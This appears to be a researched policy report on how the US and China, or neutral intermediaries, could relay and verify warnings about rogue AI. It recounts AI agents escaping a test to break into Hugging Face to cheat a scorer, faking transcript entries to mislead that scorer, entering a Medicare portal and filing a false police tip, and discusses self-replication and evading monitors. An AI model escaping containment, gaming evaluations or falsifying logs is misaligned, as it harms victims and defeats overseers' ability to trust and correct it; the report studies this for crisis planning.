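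Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements each government published afterwards, which are nearly the same. Both governments promised a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American statement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses AI. The US said the next exchange would take place by November, and China said in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

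Bessent spoke about the channel again on 10 November, describing a direct way to send alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that either side should be able to warn promptly of serious incidents involving its models. If "its" means the sender's own models, the channel would suit a government reporting an accident with its own AI better than one that had found an AI of unknown origin. A week after the speech, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

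It isn't clear that the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

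Bessent also said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control, according to Centrum.cz, and did not mention limits on military systems. Even if both governments are sincere, a rule about who may start an operation does not establish whom to contact when an AI escapes.

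United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. Three days before that, an article by Gilad Abiri (2026) in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still had a caption describing the dialogue as due that month. No announcement of a meeting on the 27th seems to have followed. In December The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. They may have met later or in private, but the promised channel does not yet appear to be working.

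### How the channel might work

Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, or it might have nothing to pass on. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, similarly said at a forum in Hong Kong that the two sides should align their definitions and decide which incidents must be reported.

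The channel may be most valuable for preventing a mistaken accusation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Christopher LaRoche, which discusses what would happen if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government portal. LaRoche thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A hotline would at least let them try, but the assurance would be much less convincing during a war, because deliberate attacks would be under way.

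Some proposals are more specific about the channel's form. One, in the national security publication Lawfare, is for a hotline dedicated to AI incidents. Another, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, is modelled on the US-China maritime talks, in which American and Chinese officers meet regularly under a 1998 agreement to review dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. According to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), the officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, reviewed how well each side had followed the rules for such encounters, and set the agenda for the 2027 working group.

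An AI version of the US-China maritime talks would presumably have officials review recent incidents on a fixed schedule. The people sending a warning would then already know the people receiving it, and would have argued with them about what counts as an incident. But the maritime talks have not proved durable. China cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

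Recommendations from July 2026 call for keeping the channel bilateral, narrow and voluntary, and for both governments to use it routinely. Routine use is probably the easiest of these to defend, since staff who exchange messages every week will notice when the equipment breaks or the other side stops replying. A voluntary channel would let a government keep quiet about an embarrassing incident, but a duty to report might not work any better. Neither side could easily tell what the other had left out, and a government that disliked the duty could define fewer things as incidents.

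The main reason to leave third parties out is secrecy. A useful warning might describe how an AI got past a company's defences, and each additional reader could leak or misuse that information. Triolo thought the channel's durability in tense periods would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. A third government would also need its own experts, and might want something in return for its help. These are good reasons to keep the channel bilateral in peacetime, but they hold only if both governments will answer.

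### The Moscow-Washington hotline

The Moscow-Washington hotline, which opened on 30 August 1963, is the usual precedent. It used teleprinters because its designers feared that leaders might misunderstand each other on the telephone. Its main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, so it crossed two neutral countries, whose governments could not read the traffic. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so they would have noticed a fault quickly.

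The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. They exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going to help the ship. An AI incident channel would serve a similar purpose, letting one government tell the other about something alarming that the other might detect anyway, and explain that it was not an attack.

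The two governments used the hotline again during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. In all three wars they supported opposing sides but were not fighting each other. The hotline therefore shows that a direct channel can work during a war between other countries, but nobody knows whether Moscow and Washington would have kept using it if they had gone to war with each other.

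The original Washington-Moscow hotline encrypted messages with paper tapes that each government had to deliver through its embassy in the other's capital. If war had closed the embassies, the operators would have run out of tapes fairly soon, even if the cable had survived. Modern equipment can renew keys electronically, but a wartime government might not trust keys sent over a network it was worried about.

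### Lines that nobody answered

The American and Chinese record is worse. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan. Chinese officials left calls from American diplomats unanswered for hours. The two defence ministries had no dedicated line, and agreed to set one up only in 2008.

The United States and China already had a secure line in February 2023, but it did not help much. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. The equipment worked, but China refused the call as a way of showing its anger. Its defense ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

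Beijing is working on military communications with the US again. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Defence officials then held two days of talks on the subject in Washington in early November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

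The AI channel's origin in trade talks might help it in some crises. When China cancelled military talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, it also suspended climate talks, but its countermeasures did not include trade. A channel run by trade officials might therefore survive a dispute that stopped military talks. A military channel would probably be more likely to survive a war, because governments at war impose sanctions and stop trade talks, while their armies still have a reason to contact each other.

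North Korea has gone furthest in shutting off hotlines as a protest. It cut its lines with South Korea in June 2020 over leaflets activists were sending across the border. It restored them in July 2021, stopped answering about two weeks later because of a US-South Korean military exercise, and resumed in October. It stopped answering again in April 2023. These decisions were all political, so better equipment would not have kept the lines open.

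Direct lines can also work between states that are fighting each other, as India and Pakistan showed in May 2025. Their armies' directors of military operations have a hotline, and on 10 May, three days after India began striking targets in Pakistan, the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart. They agreed to stop firing that afternoon. The two governments had expelled some of each other's diplomats but had not broken off relations. The United States had also been pressing them to stop, and India disputes how much that mattered, but the two armies had been exchanging missiles and could still settle the time of a ceasefire by phone.

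War does not always cut off a direct line. Governments seem to answer when they want to limit the fighting and refuse when they want to punish the caller. An AI warning might be in the recipient's interest, but the recipient cannot know that before it answers. This favors a written channel like the 1963 hotline, because officials can read a message without agreeing to talk.

### CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology, which also produced the five-level scale for loss of control, has proposed a crisis network called CATALINK for the leaders of nuclear-armed states. Leaders would use it as a last resort when ordinary communications had failed or they no longer trusted them. Each leader would have a simple device for sending and receiving short encrypted messages. The network would not depend on the internet. Separate relays would broadcast the messages over many radio frequencies,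 so the rest would keep working if some relays or frequencies were lost. The design would be open so engineers from rival states could check it for hidden weaknesses.

Independence from the internet matters even more if the emergency is a rogue AI. The AI could be running on the networks that carry the warning, and if it could read or alter the messages, neither government could rely on what it received. Cutting off those networks might be the right way to contain the AI but could also disconnect the hotline. A separate network with very little software would be harder to attack, although the computers officials used to write warnings might still be compromised.

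CATALINK would include several states, unlike the bilateral channel in the July recommendations. If an AI spread beyond the United States and China, other nuclear powers would need to hear about it too. But the network addresses only the technical problem of keeping communications running. China refused Austin's call over a line that worked, and it could ignore a CATALINK message just as easily.

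### When a relay would help

If a direct channel works and both sides answer it, a relay adds little except delay. A relay becomes useful when the recipient refuses to answer the direct channel but would still accept a message from a third party.

Korea offers a partial precedent. In July 2025, South Korea wanted to send home six North Koreans whose boats had drifted south. Its own lines to the North were still dead, so it notified the North through the United Nations Command (UNC), which has a separate line at Panmunjom. According to South Korean officials, the North never replied, but its boats were waiting at the handover point. The UNC is hardly neutral, since it fought North Korea, but it could deliver a message that the North would not take from Seoul. If an AI warning worked the same way, the enemy might disconnect the infected machines without admitting it had read the message.

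A neutral state could also help keep the direct line running. If the embassies closed, a protecting power could carry new encryption keys and a list of the officials authorised to use the channel between the capitals, without needing to read any of the warnings. The two governments would have to arrange this before a war, while each could still choose a courier the other accepted.

If a government sent a warning and got no answer, it could ask the neutral intermediary to tell the enemy's foreign ministry that an urgent message was waiting on the direct channel, and when it had been sent. The intermediary would learn nothing about the AI, and the other government could no longer claim it had missed the warning.

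## Is a relayed warning fast enough against a spreading AI?

A relayed warning could not stop an AI that spread in minutes. If the AI took days to spread, the relay would probably cause only a small part of the delay, because most of the delay comes before the neutral receives the message and after it passes the message on.

A wartime warning would pass through eight stages. Engineers detect the AI, their government decides to tell the enemy, and officials draft and clear a message. They send it to the neutral intermediary, and the intermediary delivers it. The enemy then checks the claim, decides what to do and switches off the machines. Nobody has timed all eight stages for an AI warning between enemies, but two incidents in 2026 show how long several of them took in peacetime.

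### Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents went from a single Hugging Face machine to administrative control over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

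Two weeks earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI. Staff traced the activity to one of the company's own tests, but the people on call advised that it did not need to stop. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, after an outage, and resumed testing two days later.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI system but could not name the model behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its own data.

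OpenAI investigated more closely after a new alert on 19 July. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

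The two companies solved the puzzle within a day of comparing evidence, after each had spent more than a week with only half of the evidence. Enemies would find this much harder, because every question and answer would have to go through the neutral.

Switching everything off also took nine days, even though OpenAI owned the machines and wanted the models off. It began containing the agents on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed.

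### The Australian health portal

The other incident was slower at almost every stage. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September.

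The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for 35 and a half hours. The agency's staff then started checking the claim. They confirmed the weakness after the weekend, on 15 September, and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about it on 19 September. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

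A neutral intermediary might have delivered the warning faster, since a minister is more likely to take an ambassador's call than to read a public inbox. But it could not have shortened the 83 days between the break-in and the email.

Nobody involved in either incident was at war, and Australia is an American ally whose officials had little reason to suspect a trick. Enemies would surely take longer to decide whether to warn each other and to check the warnings they received. However, ACS found that Services Australia had rated the incident's impact as "low". Officials who thought an AI was spreading through their army's computers would presumably not wait over a weekend.

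Long delays seem to be normal. The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. That figure may overstate the delay before a private warning, because companies often tell the victim before the public. But the ledger leaves out incidents that never became public. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in tests and had disclosed only 27 of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

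### Where the time goes

The table puts these times next to those from Japan's surrender in 1945 and the Swiss messages of January 2020.

| Stage | Documented times |
|---|---|
| Detection | 9 days from the start of the break-in (Hugging Face); up to 54 days (Australia) |
| Decision to tell | Same day (Hugging Face); at least 29 days, including drafting (Australia) |
| Drafting and clearance | About a day to write an Australian minister's briefing, before clearance |
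| Transmission to the neutral | About 5 hours (1945) |
| Delivery | About 14 hours (1945); within hours, including transmission (2020) |
| Checking | About 4 days after somebody read the email (Australia) |
| Decision | Less than a day (Australia); about 52 hours (Tokyo, 1945) |
| Execution | Less than a day for one portal (Australia); 3 to 9 days for a family of models (OpenAI) |

Modern equipment transmits messages almost instantly, so a neutral with staff on duty could plausibly relay one in about four hours, most of it spent waking people and gathering them in a room. The other stages still depend mostly on people making decisions, as they did in 1945.

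AI tools might shorten the checking stage most. Hugging Face used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days it would normally have needed. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of attack commands, so it switched to an openly available model on its own machines. A government expecting a warning would benefit from having such a model ready. Outside investigators can be slower. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which came out on 26 August.

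### How fast could an AI spread?

The Slammer worm, a small self-copying program, spread about as fast as any on record. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by David Moore and colleagues, reports that after the worm appeared on 25 January 2003, the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. It slowed mainly because its own traffic clogged the networks.

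The Slammer worm was under 400 bytes and could run on an ordinary server. The files of a leading AI model are probably at least hundreds of millions of times larger, and the model needs expensive chips to run at a useful speed, so it could not copy itself across the internet in ten minutes. But it might write a small worm that could spread that fast, and direct the infected machines from wherever the model was running.

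In *RepliBench* (2025), Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on the separate skills an AI would need to copy itself. The 86 tasks included obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's files, and keeping a copy running. The models could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. The researchers concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put success on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023, but the institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions.

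Both publications predate the models that broke into Hugging Face, so they may well underrate current systems. The Hugging Face incident doesn't show how fast an AI can replicate either. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), which draws on published investigations, reports that more than 50 agents joined an improvised message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually did. OpenAI had started these agents itself and they then found the board, so they weren't copies made by one agent. The incident does suggest that an AI problem can grow from one misbehaving agent to a group within a few hours.

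### What a delay costs

If the number of copies doubles every *d* hours, a delay of *t* hours multiplies that number by 2 to the power *t*/*d*. The doubling times in this table are illustrative, since nobody seems to have published a measurement for an AI copying itself outside a test. The last column uses 135 hours, the time from OpenAI's email until the Australian portal went offline.

| Doubling time | After a 4-hour relay | After 135 hours |
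|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 times as many copies | More copies than there are computers |
| 12 hours | 1.26 times | About 2,400 times |
| 72 hours | 1.04 times | About 3.7 times |

If the AI's copies doubled every 12 hours, 1,000 copies would become about 1,260 while the neutral relayed the message. That growth is tolerable if the message would not get through otherwise. If the copies doubled every hour, there would be 16,000 by the time the message arrived, and a government with any direct way to reach the enemy ought to use it.

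In the formula, an hour of delay counts the same whether it is spent relaying the warning or checking it, but far more hours could be saved on the checking.

Real growth would eventually fall below these figures. A large model can run only on suitable chips, and many of those are in data centres whose owners would notice unauthorised use. Renting more costs money, which the AI would have to earn or steal, and sellers may ask for identification. Defenders also fight back, as Hugging Face did before it knew whose agents it was fighting. Once an AI has taken most of the machines it can reach, further delay adds few copies but gives the existing ones more time to do damage. The number of copies is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a single surviving copy could start the process again.

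### Minutes, days or weeks

A relay is useless against an AI that spreads in minutes. The Slammer worm reached nearly all its targets before a duty officer could have looked up whom to call, and even a direct hotline would have been too slow. Only defences already installed on the machines could have helped, such as the software fix that had been available for six months.

A relay becomes useful when an AI needs days to spread, but only if the sender and the recipient also act quickly. A four-hour relay makes little difference if a government has taken 54 days to notice the problem. The warning is also less useful if the enemy has already found the AI. The enemy could still learn from it where the AI came from, which Hugging Face didn't know for at least a week. In a war, that knowledge could stop the enemy from retaliating for an attack nobody ordered.

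Neutrals would be most useful in a slow dispute over whether to shut down data centres. Suppose both governments know that the AI is on their machines, it is no longer spreading much, and they are arguing about who should switch off which data centres first and for how long. The extra four hours needed to relay a message would hardly matter in an argument that lasts for weeks, and the same messages would have to go back and forth many times.

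The two sides might still be in dispute after they shut down their machines. After an agent escaped during training on 20 September, OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. According to Infobae, California alleges that the pause lasted only five days. If one army restarted its machines that soon, its enemy would want to know why before restarting its own, and a neutral intermediary could relay the question.

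### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Governments could save time by settling some of the stages in advance. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes requiring AI companies to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and having the agency coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. In the Australian case, such a rule could have cut the wait between OpenAI's discovery and its first notice to any government from at least 29 days to one, but it would not have helped OpenAI discover the incident sooner. The proposal also covers only models released to the public, and the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype.

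Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a developer's loss of control should trigger international escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox. Under the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, the trigger is mostly harm that has already occurred. But when the researchers tested their own criteria on ten incidents, a case of an autonomous agent pursuing the wrong goal produced only an alert, a step below escalation. The criteria follow existing legal exemptions for military systems, so they excluded a case of military AI targeting, even though a wartime agreement would have to cover such systems.

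The threshold for sending a warning is hard to set. Experts who spoke to VOA about the planned US-China channel had different triggers in mind. Triolo thought a likely one was an agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warnings but could produce a great many of them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. An enemy that received warnings about even a small fraction of those incidents would soon stop reading them.

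In the fastest arrangement, a warning in an agreed form would automatically disconnect the recipient's machines, without anyone having to check it or decide what to do. That would have saved more than four days in Australia. Automation would also help because people dismiss early alerts. If OpenAI had had a rule to stop the test after any alert like the one on 27 June, the agents might never have reached Hugging Face.

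But while a false alarm at OpenAI would have meant losing a test run, one in a war could leave an army without air defences during a raid. Anyone who could send or fake the warning, possibly including the AI, could switch off the army's computers. Honest mistakes would be dangerous too. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

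Enemies could more safely automate small steps that are easy to undo. For example, an agreed warning could disconnect certain data centres from outside networks for six hours while their computers kept running. The connections would then be restored unless the owner chose to keep them closed. Both governments would have approved the wording in peacetime, so the neutral could forward the warning within minutes. An enemy could still time an attack for those six hours. Each government would therefore want to exempt the computers it most needed in battle, even though the AI might be running on them.

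## How could a neutral test a claim that an AI has gone rogue?

A government might agree to a six-hour disconnection on trust. Before switching off data centres for longer, it would want to know whether an AI was behind the activity, whether anyone was directing it, where it was running, and whether a shutdown would help. A neutral could look for evidence on all four points, though each kind of evidence would expose different secrets.

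| What the recipient needs to know | Evidence that would bear on it | What the evidence would expose |
|---|---|---|
| An AI did it | Logs of commands and their timing, samples of the AI's code | Which systems the AI got into, and how their owner defends them |
| Nobody is directing it | The AI's original instructions, records of its reasoning, interviews with the developer's staff | How the developer builds its models, and what the army uses them for |
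| Where it is running | Network traffic records, matching model files, lists of chips | The location and size of data centres, and any spying on the enemy's networks |
| A shutdown would help | A map of known copies, a trial disconnection of one site | Which computers the army can't do without |

The first point is usually the easiest, because AI agents tend to leave thousands of commands in the logs, at a pace human hackers could hardly match. A single action is much harder to recognise as an AI's work. In July 2026 an Anthropic model on a test run filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's website with an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police classed it as spam. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic found such incidents by reviewing its own transcripts.

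If the sender tells the enemy that the AI is running on the enemy's machines, it may have to admit that it knows this from spying on them. The United States had the same problem in 1945, when it could not quote Japan's telegrams without revealing that it had broken the cipher.

Counting copies is difficult too. In another incident in 2026, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a dormant German programming wiki under more than 3,700 names they had chosen themselves. Simon cautions that the number of agents may have been quite different from the number of names. The people who investigated the wiki could not tell whether OpenAI had been training the agents or testing them.

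### The same traces

The hardest thing to test is whether the AI acted alone. An AI acting alone and an AI that a state is using as a weapon can exploit the same weaknesses, steal the same passwords and move between machines in the same way. The victim's logs record what the AI did, but evidence of whether anyone told it to do so is usually in files that belong to the developer or the state under suspicion.

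The victim of an attack by AI agents can easily be wrong about whether a person ordered it. Nobody ordered the break-in at Hugging Face; the agents had gone looking for ways to cheat in OpenAI's hacking test. But in its first account, Hugging Face reasonably guessed that an "attacker" had either got round the safeguards on a commercial model or picked an openly available one that had none.

In another case, somebody did give the orders. Gomez and colleagues report that a state-sponsored group linked to China ran Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, inside the group's own control software to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. A victim with only its own logs might have struggled to tell the two attacks apart. Anthropic was better placed to do so because the group was using its product.

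Even after the developer cooperates, an AI's motive can remain in dispute. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, in which the company inferred that the agents wanted the test's reference solutions. METR, which had read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, but two armies could disagree in a similar way about whether an attack was deliberate.

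Handing the model over to the neutral would not settle the claim either. Ortega noted in 2025 that tools for examining a model's inner workings could not reliably show why it had produced a particular output.

In an in-between case, a state launches an AI as a weapon and then loses control of it. Its warning that the AI has gone rogue would be true, but it would have to admit to the attack to explain the emergency. The state would be tempted to leave out the attack, and a neutral that later found the original orders might wrongly conclude that the whole warning was a lie.

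### What METR and Redwood could see

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research, two American AI safety organisations, is the closest thing so far to a neutral inspection of a rogue AI. OpenAI allowed three researchers to visit three times between 29 July and 16 August 2026, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

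OpenAI gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. This is far more than a belligerent would be likely to offer, but the investigators still could not see a good deal:

- They could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
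- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.
- OpenAI set the period they could study, which ended on 13 July. It has said that the agents compromised more of its own infrastructure after that date.
- The questions they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover its safeguards or how well it had investigated the incident.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI to choose the right material. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit, which led them to significantly expand and revise their report. A neutral that got only one visit might have published the earlier version.

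The agents had tampered with some of the evidence themselves. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such faked entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden examples. So a neutral would have to ask whether the AI, as well as the enemy, had altered the logs.

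The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A neutral would do better to bring its own AI model, preferably one that neither belligerent had built.

METR also admits that it wanted to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its decisions about editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A neutral would face the same pressure if it wanted both armies to let it back in.

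The terms of access matter as much as the length of the visit. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October 2026 review of its risk report but did not, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The terms were better by November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

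A neutral would need something like the November terms. If a belligerent could veto the report, its enemy would never know whether a missing report meant that the evidence was weak or that it was secret. But deeper access takes longer. METR's related study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

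### Who decides who did it?

Governments have argued for years over who carried out cyberattacks, with no neutral body to settle the disputes. In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and leaked the company's files, shortly before the studio was due to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea. It cited similarities to earlier malicious software and links to North Korean internet addresses, but said it could not share all its evidence without endangering its sources and methods.

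Several private security researchers were unconvinced, and some suspected a former employee. North Korea denied the attack and proposed a joint investigation, which the United States rejected. The New York Times then reported that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain why the FBI was confident but disclosed little of its evidence. The US Justice Department published a much fuller case in September 2018, when it charged a North Korean programmer.

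So almost four years passed before outsiders could examine the evidence in any detail. A neutral with access to the secret material might have shortened the wait, but only if the US government had been willing to show a foreigner how it spied on North Korea.

Several people have proposed a permanent body for such disputes. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an independent organisation that would investigate cyberattacks by states and publish its evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear programmes. The same year, researchers at RAND proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of experts from universities and companies, with no government representatives. Governments have not adopted either plan.

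Leaving governments out would make the findings look more impartial, but it would also cut the experts off from the intelligence that seems to have settled the Sony case. A body investigating rogue AI would have a similar problem, because a developer would hold the decisive records, and in wartime the developer's government would probably control access to them.

### Technical ways to check

Several of the methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed would help with a claim to have detected a rogue AI, or with a shutdown. The table draws mainly on their November 2024 estimates, except for the row on file fingerprints.

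| Method | Use in a rogue AI case | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Confirm that machines are off and stay in place | Yes, if the owner lets them in |
| Interviews with staff | Find out whether anybody ordered the attack | Yes |
| Comparing file fingerprints | Show that the same AI is on both sides' machines | Yes |
| Limits on data leaving a data centre | Slow an AI that is trying to copy itself | Nearly: it needs minor changes to existing equipment |
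| Sealed processing on AI chips | Test a model without revealing it | Partly, but perhaps not secure against a state |
| Tamper-proof monitors attached to chips | Show what the chips are running | No |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Rerun the AI under observation | No |

The last option, a sealed facility on neutral ground, would be the most ambitious. The sender would deliver a copy of the AI and its original instructions, and the neutral would run it on machines with no outside connection to see whether it attacked without orders. If it did, the claim would look much stronger. But the sender could supply a different model, and a rogue AI might behave well if it recognised the test. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" even for peacetime agreements.

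File fingerprints are much simpler. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Identical files always give the same hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a large unknown file from its hash. Each side could send the neutral the hashes of suspicious files, and the neutral would report any matches without seeing the files. A match would be strong evidence that the same software was on both sides' machines, but it would not show who had put it there. Changing a single character in a file gives a completely different hash, so an AI that had compressed or retrained itself would not match.

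Confirming that an AI has been shut down is probably easier than proving it has gone rogue. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings can show what chips are computing if the owner is trying to hide it. But a building that draws almost no power is not running a large AI, so an inspector with a meter and a few cameras could check for a shutdown without learning what the computers had been doing.

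However, the inspector could vouch only for the buildings on the list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban any group of more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty's aim is to prevent secret training, but the threshold gives some idea of how small a hidden site could be and still matter. Unlisted chips would be sought through supply records, informants, power monitoring and short-notice inspections, all of which an army at war would resist.

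Limiting the data that leaves a data centre might be an acceptable compromise. Scher and Thiergart suggest it as a way to stop distant sites from training a model together while still letting them answer text queries. The same limit would slow an AI trying to escape. If its files totalled 500 gigabytes and the building could send out only one megabit a second, a full copy would take about 46 days. The army could keep using its planning software in the meantime. But the AI could still send out a small worm or give harmful instructions to machines elsewhere.

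### Which incidents deserve a warning?

A neutral would also need a rule for which claims to take up at all. The criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested take the form of eight questions, which an assessor asks in order:

1. Did an AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military systems?
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal or leak the model's files, or did the developer lose control?
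4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it?
6. Would containing it require several countries?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

A yes to the third question leads directly to international escalation. Otherwise, depending on the answers, the result is escalation, an alert (which means sharing information), or no international response.

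The researchers tested ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including the espionage with Claude Code, two led to alerts, and three led to neither. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin dropped out because nobody had confirmed that an AI was involved. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

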